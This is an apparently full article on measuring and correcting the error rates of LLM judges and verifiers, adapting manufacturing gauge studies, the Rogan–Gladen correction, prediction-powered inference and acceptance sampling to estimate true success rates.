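| Appraiser | Kappa with reference | Bad parts passed | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 3 of 48 (6.3%) | 5 of 102 (4.9%) |
| B | 0.92 | 3 of 48 (6.3%) | 2 of 102 (2.0%) |
| C | 0.77 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 9 of 102 (8.8%) |

The third column is the false-pass rate β, which quality engineers call the miss rate. The last column is 1 − s, which they call the false-alarm rate. AIAG's guidelines accept a miss rate of up to 2%, treat one between 2% and 5% as marginal, and reject anything higher. All three appraisers have a good kappa but an unacceptable miss rate. Kappa counts false passes and false fails as the same kind of disagreement, so a high kappa is not evidence of a low β.

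The estimates are also rough. Even if all 48 decisions were independent, three misses would be compatible with a β between 1.3% and 17%. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 2%, an appraiser would have to reject 149 different bad parts without a miss.

The study's raw data show how strongly β depends on the choice of parts. Eleven of the 16 bad parts were well outside the limits, and the appraisers rejected them in all 99 decisions. The other five were borderline, and the appraisers passed them in 12 of 45 decisions, or 27%. A team that included only obvious rejects would have measured a β of zero with the same people and the same gauge. AIAG notes that a good process produces so few borderline parts that a random sample may contain none, and it recommends deliberately adding some to make a "salted sample". This exposes errors that a random sample would miss, but the measured error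 rate is no longer the rate in production.

### Checks between studies

A gauge study describes a tester during one short period. To find out whether the tester has changed since, engineers keep a master part and measure it at regular intervals, such as every day or week, taking three to five measurements each time. They plot the average of each set on a control chart. The chart has limits above and below the long-run average, and random error should rarely push a point outside them. In AIAG's example, a team measures a master part five times per shift for four weeks. The averages centre on 6.02, and all of them fall within the limits of 5.75 and 6.30.

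If a laboratory has established the master's reference value, the same readings can reveal bias. In another AIAG example, 15 readings of a part with a reference value of 6.00 average 6.007. The difference is well within random error, so the engineers leave the gauge alone. If random error couldn't explain the difference, they would recalibrate the gauge or subtract the offset from its readings.

AIAG sets no universal interval for these checks. The interval depends on how heavily the factory uses the gauge, how harsh the conditions are and how often the gauge has needed repair or recalibration. When a tester fails a check, every unit it has passed since its last good check is suspect, so frequent checks also reduce the number of suspect units.

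For a pass/fail tester, the masters are known-good and known-bad units. If the tester passes a known-bad unit at the start of a shift, something is wrong. This check catches failures that no guard band can prevent, such as a loose contact or a test that never ran. A grossly defective unit reveals only a tester that has stopped working, so the factory also needs units just outside the limit to detect a slight loss of accuracy. Masters can wear out from handling, so they need to be checked too.

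Factories with several testers also run the same units through all of them and compare the results. In the circuit-board example, station B reads 2 milliamps higher than station A. If the upper limit were 75 milliamps, station A would pass board 3 both times, but station B would pass it once and fail it once.

### The same judge on the same input

For an LLM judge, the outputs it evaluates correspond to parts. Running the judge repeatedly on the same input measures repeatability. Changing the model, prompt or answer order corresponds to changing operators and measures reproducibility.

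An AI judge may not be perfectly repeatable even at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. Zhu and Zhang (2026) report such a case in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They had planned to study how well a model can predict, from part of the working, whether a solution to an arithmetic problem will be correct. They set minimum standards for the judge's stability in advance, but the judge twice failed to meet them, so they never ran the study.

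In the first campaign, the judge gave each of four solutions to a problem a probability of being correct. On a repeat, the probabilities typically moved by 0.007, well within the limit of 0.03. But the typical rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.40, well below the standard of 0.90. The main reason was that only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions. On the rest, the scores were almost identical, so tiny changes in them changed their order. A gauge study would have the same problem if all the parts were the same size.

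In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten candidates at once. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests and repeated them at least 24 hours later, identical to the byte. They required 99 identical rankings and got 78. Then they looked for the cause:

- Time made no difference. Rankings from the same day matched 80.5% of the time, and rankings from different days 80.0%.
- Four providers had the same problem. Their typical same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.
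- Running a model on a private server helped while the server was quiet, with 98.7% agreement. Under load from other requests, agreement fell to 89.3%.

Load can matter because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect rounding in the calculations. The private server used software designed to prevent this, but it only partly worked. Zhu and Zhang do not claim that batching explains the results on the public services, where they could not observe it.

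Requiring an identical ranking of ten candidates is strict, because a single swap between neighbours counts as a failure. The judge ranked the same candidate first in 95 of the 100 repeats. A single pass/fail verdict is probably even more consistent, except on outputs near the judge's threshold. Combining several runs also makes the ranking more consistent. In a simulation, two rankings that each combined five runs matched exactly 98% of the time.

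A study can also make an AI judge look more consistent than it is. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that 99.8% of repeated requests had at first returned a saved copy of the first response, because the service relaying requests to the models was caching responses. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges never contradicted themselves.

### Changing the prompt, the answer order or the model

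A judge's verdict often changes after small changes to the input that should not affect it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at the research organisation RAND, that rewrites responses and checks whether a judge gives the expected verdict. On HarmBench, a set of responses that are either harmful or not, the four judges tested gave the expected verdict an average of 72% of the time after a paraphrase, but only 50% to 62% of the time after changes to line breaks, spaces or indentation. The test used only ten original responses, so the exact figures mean little.

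Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the effects of answer order and of replacing the judge. They compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of labelled judgments. When they swapped the order of two responses, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its preference 32% of the time, and the newest MiniMax model still did so 14.7% of the time.

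Yang and colleagues found that bigger or newer judges were not reliably better. They made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant gain in only two, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On LLMBar, a deliberately difficult set of response pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a significant difference. The largest Qwen3 model was no better than the smallest on two of the four sets, and no judge was best on all of them.

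Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, adapted the gauge study itself. Their judges choose between responses A and B, and a statistical model splits the log-odds of each verdict for A into parts:

log-odds = a × q + b + d + k + random error

Here q is the judges' shared preference on that item, a is how strongly this judge responds to it, and b is this judge's general tendency to choose A. When conditions change, such as through a swapped order or a stricter prompt, d is the effect on all judges and k is the extra effect on this one. In a factory, q would describe the part, b the operator and d the conditions.

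From the fitted model, Ba and colleagues calculate a risk score for each item. The score rises if the judges' shared preference is unclear, if individual judges are unsure or contradict what the others predict, or if the verdict is sensitive to conditions. It requires no reference verdicts. They used those only afterwards, to check whether low-risk items had fewer errors:

| Benchmark | Judges | Majority verdicts that were wrong | Wrong among the half with the lowest risk |
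|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% |

The score would help a developer decide which verdicts a person should review. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the judges agreed on the wrong response, and the score flagged it because their preference depended heavily on conditions. But between 6% and 24% of the verdicts in the half that the score rated safer were still wrong. The q in the formula is the judges' collective preference, so the score can't distinguish a correct verdict from a mistake that all the judges make confidently under every condition.

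### How many items, judges and repeats?

Many developers use LLM judges to compare AI systems on a benchmark, and they usually try to reduce noise by adding questions. Anand calculated how far that can go, using 350,000 judgments. On the standard benchmarks, nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each. The variance of the error in a system's score, relative to the other systems, is

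V(system × item)/I + V(system × judge)/J + V(system × item × judge)/(I × J) + V(repeat)/(I × J × R)

where I, J and R are the numbers of items, judges and repeats. The second term covers cases where a judge consistently favours one system more than other judges do, perhaps because it likes that system's style. Neither items nor repeats appear in that term, so with a single judge the error remains however long the benchmark is. Repeats reduce only the last term, which extra items and judges reduce too.

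Reliability here means the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between systems, and 0.8 is a conventional target. With one judge and unlimited questions, MT-Bench, a popular benchmark of conversations, could reach a reliability of only 0.60. That estimate is based on all nine judges, some of which Anand included because they were weak or old. With only the six current models, the maximum for a single judge rose to 0.798. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would take five of those judges.

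Anand first used a generic scoring guide. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3 in a matched comparison. Asking judges which of two answers was better, rather than for a score, raised the ceiling to 0.986, although this test covered only 11 systems. It also introduced an order effect, in which a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

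Many published improvements are smaller than this kind of noise. With one judge and MT-Bench's full 80 questions, the smallest difference Anand could reliably detect was 0.54 points on the five-point scale. All 17 MT-Bench improvements Anand extracted from published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17.

### Repeatable and wrong

A ruler with its first centimetre missing gives the same wrong length every time, whoever uses it. Similarly, a verifier that passes everything has perfect repeatability and reproducibility, even though its β is 100%. Agreement alone cannot show that verdicts are correct, however many runs, prompts and judges a study includes.

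AI judges repeat their mistakes. Yang and colleagues ran the same judge several times on each item and found that the Qwen3 models' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 between runs. A majority vote of five runs raised the smallest model's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Some statistics from educational testing can hide the problem because they produce a reliability figure without any reference verdicts. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026; unrelated to the work of Zhu and Zhang) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten facts. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every fact was known. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A user who took KR-20 as the judge's reliability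 would therefore have given a flawless judge the same rating, about 0.52.

KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu could move KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only the set of answers. The tester's percentage in the supply-current example had the same weakness, rising from 15% to 51% when the boards became more alike.

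Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose checking a judge's consistency first and comparing it with human ratings only if it passes. This order is sensible because an unstable judge isn't worth calibrating. To test consistency, they add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the prompt. They also take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, but Zhu objects that reliability, too, varies with the spread of the samples.

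Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative than calculating KR-20. Haiku wrongly accepted 10.4% of the facts that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The comparison also showed that 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so rewriting those lines would be an obvious first step.

Dev and colleagues also used known-bad items to test four judges. They edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that each broke a rule in the judge's instructions. Three of the judges missed 2 violations each, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5. With so few records, the 95% intervals for β are wide, about 2% to 38% for 2 misses and 11% to 59% for 5. The study can't establish which judge is better, but it shows that none of the four could be trusted to catch everything.

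### Recalibrating after a model change

A factory that replaces a tester qualifies the new one before using it. The equivalent for a judge is to run the old and new versions on the same known-good and known-bad outputs, and to compare β and the sensitivity s separately. Overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose that an upgrade has these effects on 1,000 good and 1,000 bad outputs:

| | Old judge | New judge |
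|---|---|---|
| Good outputs passed | 850 | 950 |
| Bad outputs passed | 50 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of passes that are bad | 5.6% | 13.6% |

The accuracy is identical, but β has tripled. Anyone who kept the old error rates would greatly underestimate the number of bad outputs among the passes. The same comparison is also needed after a change to the prompt, the scoring guide, the answer format or the software that extracts the verdict from the judge's response.

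A developer may not know that a judge has changed. Zhu and Zhang point out that an undated model name can start to refer to a different model, and that even a fixed version runs on infrastructure that the provider can alter. Some providers attach a code meant to identify the configuration, but these codes were of little use. One provider returned 19 different codes in a day of testing, while another returned the same code throughout even though 12% of repeated rankings differed.

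The practical alternative is a routine check like the one with the master part. Suppose a judge normally passes 5% of bad outputs (β = 5%), and a developer gives it 50 new known-bad outputs every week, with an alarm if 7 or more pass. False alarms would occur in about 1% of weeks. If β rose to 20%, the alarm would have a 90% chance of going off in the first week. If β only doubled to 10%, that chance would be 23%, so catching smaller changes requires more items or more weeks of testing.

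The known-bad outputs need replacing when the model under evaluation changes, even if the judge stays the same, because a β measured on weak models can be far too low for strong ones. This happened with one verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

### Do planted bad items resemble natural ones?

Experts take a long time to find and label natural mistakes. Planting mistakes in correct work is much faster, but β then depends on which mistakes the developer plants.

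Zhu and Zhang tested this with worked arithmetic solutions. They planted five types of slip, such as off-by-one errors, and had a judge rank each correct solution against nine wrong ones. In 3,060 comparisons, the judge preferred the correct solution 76% of the time when the other solution's final answer was wrong by less than 0.1%, and 99% of the time when it was wrong by 10% to 100%. Most of this difference came from the mix of slip types at each error size. Within four of the five types, larger errors were no easier to detect, although the overall figures resemble those of a gauge that detects large errors more easily than small ones. For off-by-one slips that changed the answer by at least 100%, the judge preferred the correct solution only a third of the time, which is worse than chance, though there were only 36 such comparisons.

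A factory can order bad parts by their distance from the limit and assume that the more distant ones are easier to catch. But an AI judge's success on large planted errors may be no evidence that it will catch small ones, or even large errors of another type.

The difficulty of planted items is also somewhat arbitrary. In Zhu's first set of science answers, the judges' scores correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 with the correct scores, which left almost no errors to study. Zhu then built a harder set, often by replacing a missing fact with a similar-sounding statement on the same topic, and the 10.4% false acceptance rate comes from that set. Neither set is obviously closer to what a real student or model would write.

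Planting a violation can also fail outright. Human reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 agent records that were supposed to contain violations, mainly because safety restrictions limited the model planting them. Without that review, a judge could have been penalized for passing a record that contained no violation. Even when planting succeeds, the planted errors may leave out whole kinds of error, as the studies of mutation testing found.

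How much this matters depends on the purpose of the check. Planted items work well for detecting drift. AIAG does not require a master part's true value to be known for tracking stability, because stability depends only on whether the readings have changed. Likewise, if a judge rejected a planted error last month and passes it now, something has changed, whether or not real models make that error.

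A planted set of errors estimates β accurately only if its mix of error types matches that of the model's natural mistakes. Suppose a judge passes 30% of subtle reasoning errors and 2% of wrong final answers. A planted set with equal numbers of each would give a β of 16%. The true figure is 4.8% if only a tenth of the model's real mistakes are reasoning errors, and 27.2% if nine-tenths are. A developer can therefore use planted items to measure β for each type of error, then weight the results by how common each type is in a labeled sample of the model's natural mistakes. This still assumes that a planted reasoning error is as hard to spot as a natural one, and it leaves out any type of mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

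## How can the true success rate be recovered from an imperfect verifier?

A developer can estimate the true success rate Y from a verifier's pass rate with a short calculation, after measuring the verifier's sensitivity s and false-pass rate β on outputs with known verdicts. The method comes from medicine, where the share of people who test positive for a disease is a poor estimate of the share who have it. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed how to correct that estimate in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*.

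The observed pass rate p is the denominator of the escape-rate formula, which adds the good passes to the bad ones:

p = Ys + (1−Y)β

Solving for Y gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

Y = (p − β) / (s − β)

Suppose that 80% of a model's outputs pass, and that the verifier passes 95% of good outputs (s = 0.95) and 30% of bad ones (β = 0.30). The true success rate is then (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 76.9%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 769 are good and 231 are bad. The verifier passes 731 of the good ones and 69 of the bad ones, so about 8.7% of the 800 passes are false.

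The raw pass rate is only 3 points too high because 38 false fails partly offset the 69 false passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two errors cancel exactly when the true success rate Y equals β/(β + 1 − s), which is 86% for this verifier. The pass rate overstates the success rate of any model below that level and understates it for any model above. For example, a model with a true success rate of 30% would pass 49.5% of the time.

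The correction fixes the average but doesn't identify which 69 of the 800 passed outputs are false passes. A developer who ships all 800, or trains a model on them, will also be using the 69 false passes.

### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Suppose the developer measured β on only 50 known-bad outputs, of which 15 passed. The 95% confidence interval for β then runs from about 18% to 45%. Even if s and the pass rate are exactly right, the results vary a lot:

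| β | True success rate | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 81% | 4% |
| 30% | 77% | 9% |
| 45% | 70% | 17% |

The success rate changes by about 11 points, while the share of false passes roughly quadruples. Someone who mainly wants to know how much to trust a pass therefore needs a much better estimate of β or a direct audit of the passes.

The correction also becomes unstable as s approaches β. The difference s − β is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. At J = 0, the pass rate is the same whatever the success rate, so no formula can recover Y from it.

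The lenient judges that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback come close to this. For a judge with s = 0.96 and β = 0.75, J is 0.21, so an error of 1 point in the pass rate becomes an error of almost 5 points in Y. If the true success rate is 92.5%, a test on 1,000 items gives a 95% interval from about 86% to 99%, even if s and β are known exactly. The six models with human labels in that study had success rates between 86.5% and 95.4%, so a test of this size with this judge could hardly distinguish them.

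For the same judge, the expected pass rate must be between 75% and 96%. An observed rate of 97% would give an estimated success rate of 105%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, treats such impossible results as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Chance can also push an estimate slightly out of range when the sample is small.

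### Counting both samples

An honest confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in p, s and β together. Lee and colleagues start from this approximate variance:

Var(Y) = [p(1−p)/n + (1−Y)²β(1−β)/m₀ + Y²s(1−s)/m₁] / (s−β)²

Here n is the number of outputs in the test sample, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known-bad and known-good outputs in the calibration sample. The interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each calibration group, so that a verifier that makes no mistakes on a small sample doesn't look perfect.

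The margin in the running example is ±7.8 points with 1,000 test outputs, 50 known-bad outputs and 100 known-good ones. Running the verifier on a million test outputs would reduce it only to ±6.8 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 150 known-bad and known-good outputs.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with s = 0.9 and β = 0.3. Their 95% intervals, which account for this uncertainty, contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of Y where the errors canceled.

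The method also divides the labelling between good and bad outputs. If the verifier is fairly accurate, the best ratio is approximately

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[β/(1−s)]

The developer first labels a pilot sample, such as ten good and ten bad outputs, to get rough values of s and β. The formula then determines how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. In the running example, the ratio is about 0.6 known-bad outputs for every known-good one. The developer needs more known-good outputs, even though β is much larger than 1 − s, because most of the model's outputs are good, so an error in s affects more of them. If only 30% of outputs passed, the ratio would be almost 6 known-bad outputs for every known-good one.

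### When are human labels alone better?

A developer who can label only 150 outputs could ignore the verifier and choose the outputs at random. In the running example, this gives a margin of ±6.7 points, slightly narrower than the corrected estimate's margin with a million verdicts.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction estimates the success rate better than human labels alone. They assumed that both methods use the same number of randomly sampled human labels, that judge verdicts are unlimited, and that the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. The judge must be right more than 85.4% of the time on each kind of output. At 90% accuracy, the correction does better if the true success rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, between 6% and 94%. The judge is less useful for very strong or very weak models because a small sample of human labels already estimates their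 success rates precisely.

A conference poster by Lee and colleagues reports that none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena was good enough yet, although stronger judges came closer. Chatbot Arena's reference is a user's choice between two responses, which is partly a matter of taste, so judges of correctness may do better.

### One formula with different weights

Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to measure s and β. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under test, this wastes information, because the labels also directly show how often the model succeeds. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023, also uses this information. It takes the verifier's pass rate and subtracts the average amount by which the verifier overstated success on the labelled sample.

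These methods turn out to be versions of one formula:

estimate = share of labelled outputs that are good + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs)

The weight λ is 0 for human labels alone and 1 for PPI. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the variance. With unlimited verdicts, this λ is the chance that a passed output is good minus the chance that a failed output is good. In the running example, it is 0.91 − 0.19 = 0.72. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that Rogan–Gladen is the same formula with λ = 1/(s−β).

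| Method | λ | Margin with 150 random labels and unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±6.7 points |
| PPI++ | 0.72 | ±4.9 points |
| PPI | 1 | ±5.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.54 | ±7.2 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen under these conditions, unless the verifier is perfect. They also proved that no standard estimator can improve on PPI++ for pass/fail verdicts in large samples. Fitting Y, s and β together by maximum likelihood performs equally well.

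The next test used Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and about 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they excluded almost nothing. But the textbook formula gives a width of about 0.25 for the human labels alone, so the judges, whose J was only 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added little or no information.

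### If the share of good outputs changes

Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++, while Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wider intervals. They disagree because they make different assumptions about where the labels come from.

If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under test, any difference between the two pass rates is due to chance, and multiplying it by 1.54 only amplifies the noise. If the developer reuses labels from an older model, the difference may be real. A real change of 1 point in the success rate moves this verifier's pass rate by only 0.65 points, so the developer has to multiply the difference by 1.54 (1/0.65) to recover the change in the success rate.

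Suppose the labels come from the model with a 76.9% success rate, and a new model passes 60% of the time under the same verifier. If s and β have not changed, the new model's true success rate is 46.2%. Rogan–Gladen gives this answer, while PPI gives 57% and PPI++ 62.5%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that fixed the test outputs' success rate at 50% and varied the calibration outputs' rate from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

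### If the verifier's error rates change

Rogan–Gladen still works when Y changes, but only if s and β stay fixed. Suppose that the new model's mistakes are harder to spot and β has risen from 0.30 to 0.50. The model's true success rate is still 46.2%, but it now passes 71% of the time. A developer who uses the old β gets an estimate of 63%. The extra false passes add 10.8 points to the pass rate, and dividing by J, which is 0.65, gives an error of 16.6 points. A lower J would make the error larger.

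Such changes in β do happen, as with the verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey that was much worse at catching strong models' mistakes.

Sensitivity can change too. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider a judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own. When a better model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge fails a correct answer. They prove that on questions with two possible answers, the judge ranks a set of better models in the reverse of their true order if each model gets right everything the judge does, and more.

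Fiedler tested the corrections on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, where the right answers are known. The task was to estimate how much more accurate Gemma 3 12B was than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
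| Rogan–Gladen, shared s and β | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate s and β | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, applying the same judge error rates to both models made the better model look 33 points worse, and the true difference was well outside the interval. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the difference, and its interval also missed the true value. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced similar errors.

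Fiedler recommends that developers measure J separately for each model and report the difference with a confidence interval. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates, but sharing can still be unsafe without one. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a confident wrong answer. The check also requires labels for every model, so sharing saves less labeling.

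Estimating s and β separately for groups of outputs is a partial remedy. Lee and colleagues suggest, for example, correcting short and long responses separately and averaging the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into its estimate and has a version for groups with different rates. Grouping works only if the error rates are stable within each group, so it helps little if β rose because the new model makes subtler mistakes in responses of every length.

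### Fitting many judges at once

Jain and colleagues tried to correct for lenient judges by fitting fourteen of them together. The judges had also written feedback, and each judged the feedback of all fourteen, which produced 196 pass rates. The equation for p applies to each pass rate. Together, the 196 equations have 14 unknown success rates and 28 unknown error rates, and the method searches for the values that fit best.

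Pass rates alone can't determine the true success rate, because a high pass rate may mean good feedback or lenient judges. The method therefore penalizes estimates that depart from the success and error rates measured on human-labelled feedback. The penalty is largest for errors in estimating how well the judges reject bad feedback, where they were weakest.

Without labelled feedback, the largest error in a model's estimated success rate was 15.8 points. Labelling one model's feedback reduced the error to that of the best voting scheme. With labels for five models' feedback, the error for the sixth model averaged 1.2 points.

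This last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the six models had similar success rates. Predicting each model's rate as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, as Rogan–Gladen does when developers reuse labels.

### Small samples

Many evaluations have fewer than 100 items and are meant only to show whether one system is better than another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that applies PPI++ to nine common statistical tests for such comparisons, including rank-based tests, which earlier versions of PPI did not cover.

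Arawjo's simulations show that a judge can agree well with people and still produce false differences between systems. With ratings from 1 to 5, statistical tests on raw judge scores found the most false differences when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9 on several standard measures, where 1 is perfect. This is likely because a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error. With pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced false differences, but one judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them about 37% of the time, compared with the intended 5%.

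In a constructed example, a student tests whether a new prompt improves an AI tool's written feedback. The judge is biased towards long responses, and the new prompt makes them shorter. On 60 items, the judge's scores show almost no difference between the prompts (−0.08 points out of 25). After the student labels 15 items under each prompt, the corrected difference is +1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the 1.5-point gain built into the example. The judge's agreement with the human labels is 0.83 by a common measure.

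Evalstats requires at least 15 human labels per system, and Arawjo recommends 30 or more. The developer must choose the labeled items at random and must not use them to adjust the judge's prompt. These label counts are minimums for a valid test, and the result can still be imprecise. With 30 labels and the verifier from the running example, the margin on a single success rate is about ±11 points.

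Arawjo's approach is stricter than Lee and colleagues' because it needs fresh labels for every system in the comparison. This takes more labelling but protects against the kind of error in Fiedler's biology test.

### How many labels can a judge save?

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For pass/fail verdicts,

ρ² = Y(1−Y)(s−β)² / [p(1−p)]

PPI++ estimates the success rate by combining a judge's scores on all N outputs with human labels on m of them. The estimate is about as precise as one based on m/[1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)] human labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. With 50 labels, 1,000 outputs and ρ² = 0.4, this is equivalent to about 81 labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

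Dorner and colleagues proved that adding a judge's verdicts makes each label worth at most 1/(1−ρ²) labels used alone, however many outputs the judge evaluates. This limit applies to any unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box and uses a random sample of labels. They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. In that case, a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

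Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and 950 of the judge's verdicts are also right. There are then 50 bad answers, and the judge makes 50 mistakes. At best, it catches all 50 bad answers but also rejects 50 good ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. Each label is then worth 1.9 labels used without the judge. At worst, the judge passes every answer, which makes it useless even though its verdicts are 95% accurate.

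The same verifier also saves fewer labels as the model improves. In the running example, each label combined with the verifier is as informative as 1.9 labels alone when the success rate is 76.9%, but only 1.4 when it is 95%, even if s and β stay the same.

In practice, the savings in labels were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench conversations. With pass/fail verdicts, each label was worth less than two labels used without a judge, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, but each label was still worth less than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

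Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can vary widely between models, so a developer has to estimate it again for each one unless further assumptions justify reusing s and β from other models. Reusing them would avoid the limit, because it requires no new labels.

The limit of two also doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which may be true of unit tests. Yao and colleagues' audit of SWE-bench Verified implies a ρ² of about 0.7, so each human label would be worth 3.4 labels. On DeepSWE, where most attempts failed and many of the passes were refuted, the same calculation gives 1.7. Both figures assume that the official tests rejected no correct patches and that the audit's verdicts were right.

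## How many passed items must be audited to bound the escape rate?

To find out how far to trust a pass, a developer can carefully check a random sample of passed outputs and count the bad ones, without estimating s and β. Factories do this with finished goods and call it acceptance sampling. Its formulas give the number of passes the developer has to check to keep the bound on the escape rate below a given limit.

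### Lots, samples and acceptance numbers

A lot is a batch of items made under the same conditions. An inspector takes a random sample of n items and accepts the whole lot if at most c of them are bad, where c is the acceptance number. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of an online handbook from the US standards institute, gives the chance of acceptance for n = 52 and c = 3:

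| Share of the lot that is bad | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 73.9% |
| 7% | 50.2% |
| 10% | 22.3% |
| 12% | 11.5% |

Each figure is the binomial probability of finding three or fewer bad items in the sample. A graph of these figures is the plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve.

Sellers and buyers care about different ends of this curve. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the acceptable quality level (AQL) as the baseline defect rate for the producer's goods, which the plan should nearly always accept. The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is a high defect rate that the buyer would find unacceptable and the plan should rarely accept. With the usual acceptance probabilities of 95% at the AQL and 10% at the LTPD, the plan above has an AQL of 2.7% and an LTPD of about 12%. A lot with 7% bad items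 still has an even chance of acceptance, so a buyer who knows only the AQL can overestimate the plan's protection.

The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* shows that inspecting a fixed percentage of every lot protects small lots much less than large ones, though companies once used this method in the belief that it gave constant protection. If 4% of items are bad and inspectors check 10% of the lot, allowing no bad ones, a lot of 50 passes 81% of the time, but a lot of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. The absolute size of the sample matters far more than its share of the lot. A developer who spot-checks 10% of passes therefore learns very little from checking 5 of 50, but a great deal from checking 500 of 5,000.

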